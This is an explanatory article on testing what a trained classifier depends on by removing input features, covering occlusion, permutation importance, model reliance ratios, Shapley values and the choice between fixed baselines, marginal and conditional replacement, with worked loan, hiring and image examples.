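# Removing input features to test what a trained classifier depends on

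## What it means to remove a feature from a classifier

A classifier is a function that takes the features of a case and returns a score for each label the case might have. Features may be columns in a table, patches of an image or words in a text. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) formally defines a classifier as a function $f$ that maps every combination of feature values to a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per label. During training, a learning algorithm fits this function to cases whose labels are already known. After that the function stays fixed, so the same input always produces the same scores.

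A classifier fitted to the passenger list of the Titanic uses three features: sex, age group and class of travel. With no information about a passenger, it gives a 32% chance of survival. For one adult woman in third class, it gives 67%. Her sex accounts for all of the increase, while her third-class ticket lowers her chance and being an adult lowers it slightly. These effects are easy to separate because the model is a naive Bayes classifier, whose formula has a separate term for each feature. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees can't be split up this way, so researchers often test them indirectly by removing a feature and seeing whether the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identify this reasoning with John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century method of difference, which looks for the cause of an event by comparing two situations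 that differ in only one circumstance.

### Model, data and world

The question "Does the classifier depend on this feature?" is ambiguous. Suppose a bank has a classifier that predicts whether an applicant will default on a loan, and one of its input columns is the applicant's age. Someone may want to know whether this classifier, as it stands, would return a different score if the age column held a different number. That question is about the model and has an answer even if the model is a poor one.

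Someone else may want to know whether age carries information about default in the bank's records. The answer is the same whichever classifier is fitted to those records, even though one classifier may use age and another, equally accurate, may use the length of the applicant's credit history instead. An economist may want to know whether growing older makes people less likely to default. That is a question about the world, and neither the classifier nor the records can settle it without further assumptions.

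Which question matters depends on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts two cases. An applicant whom the bank has turned down wants to know what would have to change for this particular model to approve the loan, so the explanation should be "true to the model". A biologist fits a model to gene measurements from leukaemia patients, hoping to learn which genes govern the response to a drug. The biologist isn't interested in that particular model, since many others would have fitted the data equally well, so Chen and colleagues want the explanation to be "true to the data".

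Removing features in a way that is true to the data still does not identify causes. Covert and colleagues distinguish the causes of a model's output from the causes of the outcome it predicts, because observational data seldom reveal what caused the outcome. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) add that the resulting scores are causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose. Researchers rarely state these assumptions, and the assumptions hold even less often.

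A given trained model's reliance on a feature is how much its output or accuracy shifts when someone changes or withholds the feature's value. Withholding a value is harder than changing it.

### Why a feature cannot simply be left out

Most classifiers cannot run on an incomplete input. If a classifier multiplies age by a weight, it needs a number for age. Setting a feature to zero does not remove it, because zero can be a meaningful value. An age of zero describes a newborn, and a patch of zeros in a photograph is black, which might be a shadow or a tyre.

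Some rule therefore has to supply the output for an incomplete input. Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features, $S$ the subset that the tester keeps, and $x_S$ the values of the kept features in the case $x$. Covert and colleagues require a second function, $F(x_S)$, that returns an output for every possible $S$. It should agree with the original classifier $f$ when nothing is missing, so that $F(x) = f(x)$. Its output should also not depend on the withheld values, since otherwise it would still carry some information about them.

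Some popular methods break the condition on leaks. Blurring part of a photograph removes fine detail but leaves large shapes, so a blurred mountain may still be recognisable. Another method replaces an entry in a table with a random value that differs from the original, so the replacement still contains some information about the original. Covert and colleagues conclude that neither method fully removes a feature.

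Many different choices of $F$ can meet both conditions. The classifier determines the outputs only for complete inputs, so the tester has to supply a rule for inputs with absent features. Two people can therefore run a removal test correctly on the same classifier and the same case, yet report different results. For methods built on the Shapley value (defined below), Sarpong and Commey regard this rule as often the most consequential choice.

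### The three choices behind every removal test

Covert and colleagues collected 26 published methods and showed that three choices specify each one: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the effects. The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to produce more than 60 new methods for their experiments. The scheme remains in use. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026), a study of models that predict people's successive choices, describes removal in the same terms.

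A removal rule specifies how to remove the withheld features, written $\bar S$. For example, there are four main ways to remove the age of an applicant who has a thirty-year credit history.

- A fixed baseline puts one constant in place of the real value, such as zero, the average age or, for text, a mask symbol: $F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$, where $r$ holds the constants.
- Marginal replacement draws ages from the whole population of applicants and averages the outputs: $F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average.
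- Conditional replacement draws only ages that are plausible for someone with this applicant's other features: $F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.
- Retraining without the feature fits a new model $f_S$ that never had an age column, and uses its output: $F(x_S) = f_S(x_S)$.

Marginal and conditional replacement are guaranteed to agree only if the features are statistically independent, and age and credit history are not. Marginal replacement will produce some nineteen-year-olds with thirty years of credit history. These inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the model was trained on, and the classifier may be responding more to their strangeness than to the loss of information about age. A systematic shift caused by the replacement value itself is called missingness bias. Conditional replacement avoids these impossible applicants, and Covert and colleagues argue that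 it alone is consistent with the laws of probability and the distribution of the data. It also changes the question being asked, according to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), which uses marginal replacement by default and examines the effect of conditional replacement separately.

The tester must also choose the quantity $u(S)$ to measure when only the features in $S$ are available. It may be a single prediction, $u(S) = F(x_S)$, such as one applicant's chance of default. It may be based on the loss for a single case, $u(S) = -\ell(F(x_S), y)$, where $y$ is the actual outcome and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. The minus sign makes higher values better. Or it may be based on the average loss over a whole dataset, $u(S) = -\mathbb{E}[\ell(F(X_S), Y)]$, which measures how accurate the model is overall.

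Removing a feature can change a classifier's predictions substantially while barely changing its average loss. Suppose the removal lowers an applicant's predicted chance of default from 70% to 40%. If the applicant went on to repay the loan, the classifier's loss on that case falls, so the feature had been making the prediction worse. Across thousands of applicants, cases that improve can offset cases that get worse, and the average loss may hardly change even though many individual scores do. A test based on overall accuracy can therefore miss a feature that decides who gets a loan.

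That leaves the summary. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets to try, which comes to more than a million for twenty features, and nobody wants a million numbers. The simplest summary is leave-one-out, which removes each feature once from the complete set:

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Here $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$, and $D \setminus \{i\}$ is the set of all features except $i$. The calculation takes only $d$ removals.

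Four well-known methods show how the choices combine. Occlusion, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced for image classifiers, covers one part of a picture at a time and records how the output changes. Permutation importance, which dates from Leo Breiman's work in 2001, shuffles one column of a table so that each case gets another case's value, then measures how far accuracy falls. LIME makes many copies of a single case, each with a random set of features removed, runs the classifier on all of them, and fits a simple additive formula to the outputs. Each feature's score is its weight in that formula. Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) as a single measure of feature importance to cover several earlier methods. It summarises each feature's influence by its Shapley value. The table follows the classification of Covert and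 colleagues and adds leave-one-covariate-out, the standard form of retraining.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour measured | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fixed baseline (zero) | One prediction | Leave-one-out |
| Permutation importance | Marginal replacement | Loss on a dataset | Leave-one-out |
| LIME, for images | Fixed baseline (such as grey) | One prediction | Weights of an additive formula |
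| LIME, for tables | Random values that differ from the original | One prediction | Weights of an additive formula |
| SHAP | Conditional replacement in the definition, marginal in the software's default | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | Retraining without the feature | Loss on a dataset | Leave-one-out |

The name SHAP in the table covers two removal rules, so a paper that reports "SHAP values" must also state the rule for readers to know which one was used. More generally, when two methods in the table disagree about a classifier, they may be measuring different things. Such disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six feature-scoring methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

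### When either of two inputs is enough

Leave-one-out can miss features that a model depends on, even when the model is very small. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A bank might use such a model to refuse loans to anyone with a past bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment. Suppose also that an applicant has both, so both inputs are 1, and that removing an input means setting it to a fixed baseline of 0.

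Removing either the bankruptcy or the judgment alone leaves the other in place, so the output is still 1. Leave-one-out therefore gives each input a score of $1 - 1 = 0$. But removing both changes the output from 1 to 0, so together the two inputs account for the model's entire output.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this example to criticize earlier methods that altered one feature at a time. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows the same problem in a small neural network whose output has reached its ceiling. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output. In the loan example, the measured effects of zero are correct, since clearing the bankruptcy alone would not have won this applicant the loan, but they aren't evidence that the model ignores bankruptcies.

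Correlated features can also cause a removal test to miss features that matter. If two columns nearly duplicate each other, conditional replacement can reconstruct the missing one from the other, and a retrained model can learn to use the other instead. Leave-one-out may then score both columns near zero even when, as Covert and colleagues point out, they matter a great deal as a group.

The Shapley value deals with the either-input case by removing features in combination. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the participants. Start with no features, add them one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in $u$ at the moment it arrives. Then average over every possible order. Grouping together the orders in which the same features arrive before feature $i$ gives the formula

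$$\phi_i(u) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \big),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and the binomial coefficient counts the subsets of that size that leave out $i$.

In the loan example, the bankruptcy and the judgment can be added in only two orders. Whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets a score of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = 0.5$, and the scores add up to the full change of 1. The scores always add up to $u(D) - u(\varnothing)$, the difference between having all the features and having none. Two features that make the same difference to every subset receive equal scores, a feature that never changes $u$ receives zero, and the scores for a sum of two quantities are the sums of the separate scores. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing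 the total has all four properties.

An exact answer takes a lot of computation because it requires all $2^d$ subsets of the features. In practice, researchers estimate the average from a random sample of feature orders, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed.

The score of 0.5 depends on the removal rule as well as the model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko worked the same example with a different rule, which replaces a missing input with 0 or 1 with equal probability. With both inputs missing, the average output is then $\tfrac{3}{4}$, because three of the four combinations contain a 1. That leaves $\tfrac{1}{4}$ to divide between the two inputs, so each gets $\tfrac{1}{8}$. With a fixed baseline of 1, the output never changes, and both scores are 0. The model, the case and the summary are the same in all three calculations, and only the replacement for the missing value differs. The Shapley value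 is a principled way to summarise the effects of removal, but it doesn't correct flaws in the removal rule.

### Protected attributes and proxies

These details matter in practice when the feature is a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. A classifier uses a protected attribute directly if the attribute itself is an input, and indirectly if it uses proxies, features that can stand in for the attribute because they carry information about it. Deleting the protected column prevents only direct use. Chen and colleagues note that a linear model may still depend implicitly on a sensitive feature that its makers deliberately excluded, through the features that correlate with it.

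*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, by Datta, Sen and Zick, gives the example of a moving company that uses a classifier to screen job applicants. Its inputs include sex and the ability to lift heavy weights, which correlate with each other and with who gets hired. Correlation with the decision therefore cannot show which one the classifier uses. When an analyst replaces every woman's entry for sex with a random one, the share of women approved stays at 20%. When the analyst randomises lifting ability instead, more women are approved. The classifier uses lifting ability and makes no direct use of sex. This matters legally because an employer who selects for lifting ability may be able to plead business necessity.

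The either-input problem can arise here too. Suppose the company's classifier instead rejected anyone who was a woman or who scored low on lifting. For a woman with a low score, changing only the entry for sex would not reverse the rejection, so leave-one-out would show no effect from her sex. To detect the classifier's direct use of sex, the analyst would also have to test a woman who could lift the weights.

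## Replacing the value and querying the model as it stands

A trained classifier returns an output for any input, including inputs that no real case would produce. To test whether a bank's classifier uses age, someone can change the age on an application and compare the new score with the original. Because the model and the rest of the application stay the same, any difference in the score must come from how the classifier handles age. The tester doesn't need access to the model's internals or a theory of how age relates to default, and there is no second model whose errors could affect the result.

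Retraining without the feature lacks this advantage because it compares two models, only one of which scored the applicant whom the bank turned down. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, point out that such a comparison doesn't measure how much either model relies on the feature. They call the result "algorithm reliance" because both models come from the same fitting procedure.

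### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier was really locating the object in a photograph or just using the surroundings. They had trained an eight-layer neural network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. To test it, they covered part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the network on the altered picture, and recorded the probability of the correct class along with the label that now came out on top. Then they moved the square and did the same again until it had covered every part of the picture. The effect of covering position $p$ is

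$$a_p = f_c(x) - f_c(x^{(p)}),$$

where $f_c$ is the probability of the correct class $c$, $x$ is the original picture and $x^{(p)}$ is the picture with the square at $p$. Plotting these values over the picture gives a heat map.

One of the pictures showed a Pomeranian and a ball. When the grey square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". The new label is informative because it named something else in the picture, whereas a drop in probability alone could just mean that grey squares disrupt the network.

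Zeiler and Fergus also examined the group of units in the network's fifth layer that responded most strongly to each picture. For a photograph of a car, these units responded to the lettering on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture with several objects, they responded to people's faces, but the output depended on the dog. Looking only at the most active units would have identified the wrong part of each picture. The paper gives three hand-picked examples, which illustrate the method but don't establish how often networks rely on the right part of a picture.

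The size of the square matters too. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the network can use the surrounding pixels to recover almost everything that a very small square removes. A very large square covers several objects at once.

### Choosing the constant

Other testers have used baselines other than grey. The simplest is zero, but its meaning depends on how the data are scaled. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every picture, so for their network a zero meant an average pixel. In a raw table, zero may be a real value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of blood sugar, where zero would mean a patient in mortal danger. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) describes a column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, where zero is the first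 category. The mean is less extreme, but in that column it might be 1.4, which doesn't correspond to any category.

Blurring suits photographs, but it leaves large shapes behind. It also biases the heat map towards edges and fine texture, because a pixel that already resembles its neighbours hardly changes. The columns of a table usually have no natural order to blur across, so Haug and colleagues had to average the result over 1,000 random column orders. It came out almost the same as using a constant.

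Random noise can also replace the original value. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues repeated the occlusion test with a patch of random pixel values in place of the grey square. Such uniform noise does not depend on the original value. Researchers often centre Gaussian noise on the original value, however, so the replacement still carries information about it and does not count as full removal by the standard of Covert and colleagues.

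For text, the usual replacement is a mask symbol, which has the advantage of never matching a real word. But a classifier trained without the symbol has had no chance to learn that it means "missing".

### When the real value is already the baseline

If a feature's real value in some case equals the baseline, replacing it leaves the input unchanged, so the measured effect is zero. This is true of every classifier, even one that uses only that feature. Shapley values don't help, because adding the feature makes no difference whichever other features are present.

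Suppose the bank codes women as 0 and men as 1, and a tester uses a baseline of zero. For applicants with certain finances, the classifier gives men a 70% chance of repaying and women 50%. Removing sex from a man's application lowers his score by 20 points, from 70% to 50%. Removing it from a woman's application replaces a 0 with a 0, so her score doesn't change and the test indicates that her sex did not count against her. If the bank had coded men as 0 and women as 1, the test would have found a 20-point effect for her and none for him, even though the classifier's predictions would be the same.

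The same thing happens with colours. Sturmfels and colleagues studied integrated gradients, a relative of occlusion that moves from a baseline picture to the real one in small steps. At each step it records how steeply the output changes with each pixel. It then multiplies each pixel's accumulated slope by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. With a black baseline, that difference is zero for every black pixel, so the method gives the black parts of a killer whale no credit for the label "killer whale".

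One of their experiments shows how badly this could mislead. They used pictures of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner indicated the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. The network learned to rely heavily on that corner, which they confirmed by removing it from the test pictures. But the corner is already black in a picture of a 0, so covering it with a black square would change nothing, and an occlusion test would miss the network's main clue.

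One defence of fixed baselines is that they specify what an input is being compared with. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, observe that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes no sense until someone specifies what the input should have been instead. On this reading, the woman's score of zero is correct, because the baseline was also female. Measuring what difference being a woman made would require comparing her with men.

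Sturmfels and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using the picture farthest from the original as the baseline, so that dark pixels become white and light ones black. No pixel then matches its baseline. But the replacement now depends on the original, so a white replacement pixel reveals that the original was dark.

### How much the baseline changes the answer

To compare baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 pictures that a network had classified correctly and used each baseline to rank the pixels of every picture by importance. They then deleted the top-ranked pixels and measured the score for the correct class, which should fall quickly if the ranking is good. Uniform noise and random training pictures beat most of the other baselines. Blurring did as well as they did when the pixels were also deleted by blurring. The test is circular because deleting pixels also requires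 a baseline, so it may favour whichever baseline resembles the one used for deletion. Sturmfels and colleagues reached "no conclusion about which one is the 'best.'"

Haug and colleagues ran a similar comparison of baselines on five tables of data, including credit card transactions and criminal defendants' records, with four methods of scoring features. To test each ranking, they replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured the fall in accuracy. Uniform noise had done well as a baseline on pictures, but on these tables it often produced rankings little or no better than random, as did using the value farthest from the original. Averages over training cases and Gaussian noise both did well. Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data, though they left a detailed analysis for later. Gaussian noise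 did well even though its values stay centred on the real ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a baseline represents the absence of a feature.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 scoring methods on an image network by deleting the highest-scoring pixels first. The methods' ranking depended heavily on the baseline used to replace the pixels. They also proved that the optimal method depends on the baseline even for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

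Setting inputs to zero and adding noise to them can rank a model's inputs in opposite orders, even though both calculations are right about the model. Suppose a linear model has a first input of 10 with a weight of 1, and a second input of 1 with a weight of 3. Setting an input to zero changes the output by the weight times the value, which is 10 for the first input and 3 for the second. Adding the same amount of noise to either input changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so the second input has three times the effect of the first.

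No baseline is obviously neutral. When Picard and colleagues gave the network images containing only the baseline, it still predicted classes confidently for most of the baselines they tested. They propose generating a baseline for each network by searching for an image that makes every input to the final layer zero. These baselines removed information more efficiently than the standard ones and stayed closer to the training data. However, they differ greatly between networks, so what counts as empty depends on the model.

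Trying several baselines is therefore sensible. If covering the dog's face lowers the score whether the patch is grey, black or noisy, the drop is unlikely to be due to any one colour. A score of zero under a single baseline is much weaker evidence.

### Permutation importance

Another way to avoid choosing a constant is to borrow values from other cases. Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), introduced permutation importance for a model made of many decision trees that vote on each case. Each tree is fitted to a random sample of the data, which leaves some cases that the tree has never seen. Breiman took those unseen cases, shuffled the values of one variable among them, and ran them through the tree. After doing this for every tree, he counted the votes and compared the winning label for each case with the true one. The importance of variable $j$ is the percentage increase in the error rate:

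$$I_j = 100 \times \frac{\text{err}_j - \text{err}}{\text{err}},$$

where $\text{err}$ is the error rate on unseen cases with all the variables intact and $\text{err}_j$ is the rate after shuffling variable $j$.

Shuffling keeps the same values in the column, so its average and spread don't change. No case gets a blood sugar of zero unless some patient had one. But each value is no longer connected to the outcome or other features of the case it is assigned to.

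In one example, Breiman used the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues to predict whether each member was a Republican or a Democrat. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate. A new forest trained on that vote alone had an error rate of 4.3%, about the same as a forest trained on all 16.

In a set of diabetes data, variable 2 ranked as the most important, followed by variable 8 and then variable 6. But adding variable 8 to a forest that used only variable 2 reduced the error rate only from 29.7% to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman attributes this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. If two columns are identical, a forest will pick each about equally often, and shuffling either one will raise the error rate by the same amount.

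The high score for variable 8 correctly describes the forest, which does use that column. But it would mislead a doctor deciding which measurements to take, because a forest trained without variable 8 might do nearly as well. Permutation importance measures how much the trained model depends on a variable and doesn't show whether other variables in the data could replace it.

Breiman's original measure, a count of misclassified cases, proved too volatile with many variables, according to SAS's software manual *The HPFOREST Procedure*. In 2003 he and Cutler recommended using the margin instead. The margin is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes, and it can shrink without any predicted label changing, so it captures effects that an error count misses.

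### Model reliance as a ratio

Fisher and colleagues turned Breiman's procedure into a definition that applies to any fixed model. Take two cases, $a$ and $b$, drawn independently from the population. Keep the outcome and other features of $b$, but give it $a$'s value for the feature of interest, $X_1$. The model's expected loss on such hybrids is

$$e_{\text{switch}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(X_1^{(a)}, X_2^{(b)}),\, Y^{(b)}\big)\big],$$

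where $X_2$ stands for all the other features and $\ell$ is the loss. If $e_{\text{orig}}(f)$ is the expected loss on ordinary cases, the model's reliance on $X_1$ is

$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}.$$

A value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that the loss doesn't change.

To estimate the numerator of the ratio from $n$ cases, Fisher and colleagues give each case the feature value of every other case in turn, which makes $n(n-1)$ hybrids. Suppose a classifier predicts default for anyone under 30, and the data consist of four applicants aged 22, 25, 40 and 50, of whom only the youngest defaulted. The classifier gets only the 25-year-old wrong, so its original error rate is 1/4. Swapping ages makes twelve hybrids, and the classifier is wrong on seven of them. Its reliance on age is therefore $\tfrac{7}{12} \div \tfrac{1}{4}$,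 or about 2.3.

Breiman's method would shuffle the feature's values once at random, which could give quite a different answer with so few cases. Averaging over all pairs removes that randomness. When there are too many pairs to compute, Fisher and colleagues suggest splitting the data in half and swapping the feature's values between the halves.

The ratio can also fall below 1 if a model has a relationship backwards, for example by treating a long credit history as a sign of default when it is a sign of repayment. Scrambling the feature then improves the predictions. Fisher and colleagues show that such models are typically not the best available, since there is often another model that ignores the feature and does at least as well.

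They note that one could equally define reliance as a difference, $e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}}$. The choice affects comparisons between models. If scrambling age raises one classifier's error rate from 1% to 2% and another's from 30% to 31%, the difference is one percentage point in both cases, but the ratios are 2 and 1.03. For a classifier that makes no errors, the ratio is undefined.

A model has one ratio for each feature. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) treats these ratios as a vector so that researchers can compare models that are about equally accurate but rely on different features.

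### Marginal replacement for a single case

Permutation importance and model reliance describe a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. The same borrowing of values also works for one applicant's score. This is marginal replacement. In practice, a tester keeps the applicant's own $x_S$ and estimates the average from $K$ people drawn from the population:

$$F(x_S) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big),$$

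where $x^{(k)}_{\bar S}$ holds the withheld features of the $k$-th person drawn. If the tester withholds both age and credit history, both come from the same person, so the two will fit each other. They may not fit the features that the applicant has kept.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) point out in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that a fixed baseline is a special case of the same kind of average, in which every draw returns the same value. Averaging over the whole population removes the blind spot in the earlier example. If half of the applicants are men, the woman's score without her sex is the average of 70% and 50%, which is 60%. Her actual score is 50%, so her sex lowers it by 10 points, and a man's sex raises his by 10. Swapping the codes for men and women does not change either number.

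The numbers depend on who else is in the population. If 90% of applicants were women, the average would be 52%. The woman's sex would then account for a loss of only 2 points, and the man's for a gain of 18, even though the classifier and the two applications are the same. Janzing and colleagues discuss a similar example and consider it reasonable that a value far from the average should get more of the credit for an unusual output. That makes sense if the question is why this applicant's score differs from the average. But a small contribution from a common value doesn't show that the classifier makes little use of the feature, so an auditor should look at the contributions for both groups.

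### The causal argument

SHAP originally used marginal replacement as a shortcut, because the conditional average in Lundberg and Lee's definition is hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal replacement is the right method, and that researchers working on better approximations to the conditional average were estimating the wrong quantity.

The argument rests on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Suppose someone looks up all the sixty-year-old applicants in a bank's records. They will tend to have long credit histories, so their average score reflects both age and credit history. Now suppose a clerk instead types 60 into the age box of every application and leaves the other boxes alone. The credit histories stay as they were, so any change in the average score is due to the age box.

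The clerk is performing an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes with the symbol $do$. Janzing and colleagues separate an applicant's true features from the numbers that someone enters into the classifier. Normally the two are the same, but an intervention can change the entry for age without making anybody older. The entries are causes of the output, simply because the program computes the output from them. Setting some of the entries has no effect on the rest, which therefore keep their usual joint distribution. It follows that

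$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

where $Y$ is the classifier's output. The right-hand side is marginal replacement. In these terms, keeping a feature means setting its entry to the applicant's value, and removing it means letting the entry vary as it does across the population.

This argument is appealing because its only causal claim is about the program. It holds whether age causes default or something else causes both. It also explains why conditional replacement can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Knowing that feature's value changes what one expects of the features the model does use.

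Janzing and colleagues support the argument with experiments on linear models, where they could calculate the attribution each feature should get, which is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. In one experiment they repeatedly picked four columns at random from a set of smartphone sensor readings, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and compared the Shapley values under both removal rules with the calculated attributions. Marginal replacement came closer. This is weaker support than it seems, because for a linear model marginal replacement gives exactly the calculated attributions when there are enough draws. Anyone who prefers conditional replacement would therefore reject both the standard and the result.

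The derivation is hard to fault as an account of what happens to the output when someone sets an input, but it can't show that this is the right question to ask. A biologist who wants to learn about leukaemia from a model of gene measurements has little interest in how the model's output would change if someone entered a different value.

### Cheap queries and impossible applicants

People who do want to know about the program have strong practical reasons to use this method. Removing each of 20 features in turn, with 100 draws for each, takes 2,000 queries per applicant and no training. An outsider could run the test if they can submit applications, see the scores and draw from a sample of realistic applicants. Lin and colleagues say that fixed baselines and marginal replacement are common because they are simple to estimate, whereas conditional replacement needs more complex and error-prone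 procedures.

Replacing values produces some queries that describe impossible applicants. The more strongly the features correlate, the more of these queries a test will produce, and simulations have shown that permutation scores can then be misleading.

Lin and colleagues compare two models, $f$ and $f'$, under the same removal rule. With a fixed baseline or marginal replacement, the models' outputs for an incomplete input can differ by as much as their largest difference on any possible input, whereas conditional replacement limits this to their largest difference on realistic inputs.

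Two loan classifiers could agree about every possible applicant and disagree only about teenagers with thirty-year credit histories, who cannot exist. Marginal replacement may still give them different scores for how much they rely on age. A defender of the method can reply that the classifiers are different functions and the test has correctly detected this, but the difference would never change the decision for a real applicant.

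## Filling the gap with values that fit the other features

Conditional replacement avoids impossible applicants, such as teenagers with thirty-year credit histories, by averaging a classifier's output only over people who share the applicant's remaining features. To remove the age of an applicant with a thirty-year history, the tester draws ages from other people with histories of that length. If nobody can borrow before 18, these people are all at least 48. Because every query describes a possible applicant, two classifiers that agree on all possible applicants get identical scores.

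### Why realistic queries matter

A classifier learns from realistic cases, so its training data doesn't determine what it should return for unrealistic ones. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where mixing two people's records can produce a husband who has never married. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call using such inputs a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem".

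They used simulated data, for which they knew the right explanation, to test its effect. Each of the 10,000 cases had 20 numbers. In 99% of the cases, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five were readings of the opposite value, which made the case an outlier. A tree-based detector learned to pick out the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give the first five numbers the five largest Shapley values.

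With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement produced far fewer errors. Marginal replacement did worse because mixing numbers from a "0" case and a "1" case creates a new outlier, so the detector was often responding to mismatches that the test itself had introduced. Frye and colleagues could draw from the exact conditional distribution because they had written the formula that generated the data, but someone testing a real classifier has to estimate that distribution.

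### The argument from the axioms of probability

Covert and colleagues make a more general argument, which doesn't depend on how badly a classifier behaves on strange inputs. A classifier's output is usually an estimate of the probability of each label given all the features. They propose reading $F(x_S)$ the same way, as the probability given only the features in $S$. It must then obey the laws of probability, including Bayes' rule and the rule that the probabilities of separate possibilities add up. Splitting the cases that share $x_S$ by their withheld values gives

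$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\, q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S),$$

where $q$ stands for probability. The classifier supplies the first factor. The population supplies the second, which is how common each set of withheld values is among people who match on $x_S$. The sum is the conditional average of the classifier's outputs, and no other rule satisfies the equation.

A small example shows how marginal replacement breaks it. Suppose a bank's applicants and its classifier's predictions are as follows.

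| Age | Credit history | Share of applicants | Predicted chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Short | 50% | 40% |
| Older | Short | 10% | 30% |
| Older | Long | 40% | 10% |
| Young | Long | 0% | 90% |

If we withhold the age of an applicant with a long history, conditional replacement returns 10%, because everyone with a long history has a predicted chance of 10%. Half of all applicants are young, so marginal replacement averages 90% and 10% and returns 50%.

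The proof shows that conditional replacement is the only consistent rule for a given population, but the tester may choose the population. Covert and colleagues point out that a fixed baseline is consistent with a population in which everyone has the baseline values. Drawing every withheld feature separately, as Datta and colleagues do, is consistent with a population whose features are independent. The real population is the natural choice, but the axioms don't require it.

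Janzing and colleagues could also reject the argument's starting point. In their account, $F(x_S)$ is the average output of a program after someone sets some of its entries, and that number need not be a probability about applicants. The argument is therefore convincing to someone who wants a sensible prediction from an incomplete input, but not very convincing to someone who wants to know how the program responds to its entries.

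### What the scores measure

Reading the outputs as probabilities makes it possible to say exactly what a removal test measures. Assume that the classifier is optimal, meaning that $f(x)$ is the true probability of each label given $x$. Then $F(x_S)$ is the true probability given $x_S$. If the penalty for a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the average performance with the features in $S$ is

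$$u(S) = \mathbb{E}[\log p(Y \mid X_S)] = I(Y; X_S) - H(Y).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone looks at the features, and $I(Y; X_S)$, the mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty the features in $S$ remove. Since $H(Y)$ is the same for every $S$, it cancels when the tester compares two sets of features. The leave-one-out score becomes

$$a_i = I(Y; X_D) - I(Y; X_{D \setminus \{i\}}),$$

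which is the information that feature $i$ adds to what the others already provide.

Frye and colleagues checked this reading on a random forest that predicted whether survey respondents had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They calculated the forest's Shapley values with conditional replacement, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The two sets of scores agreed.

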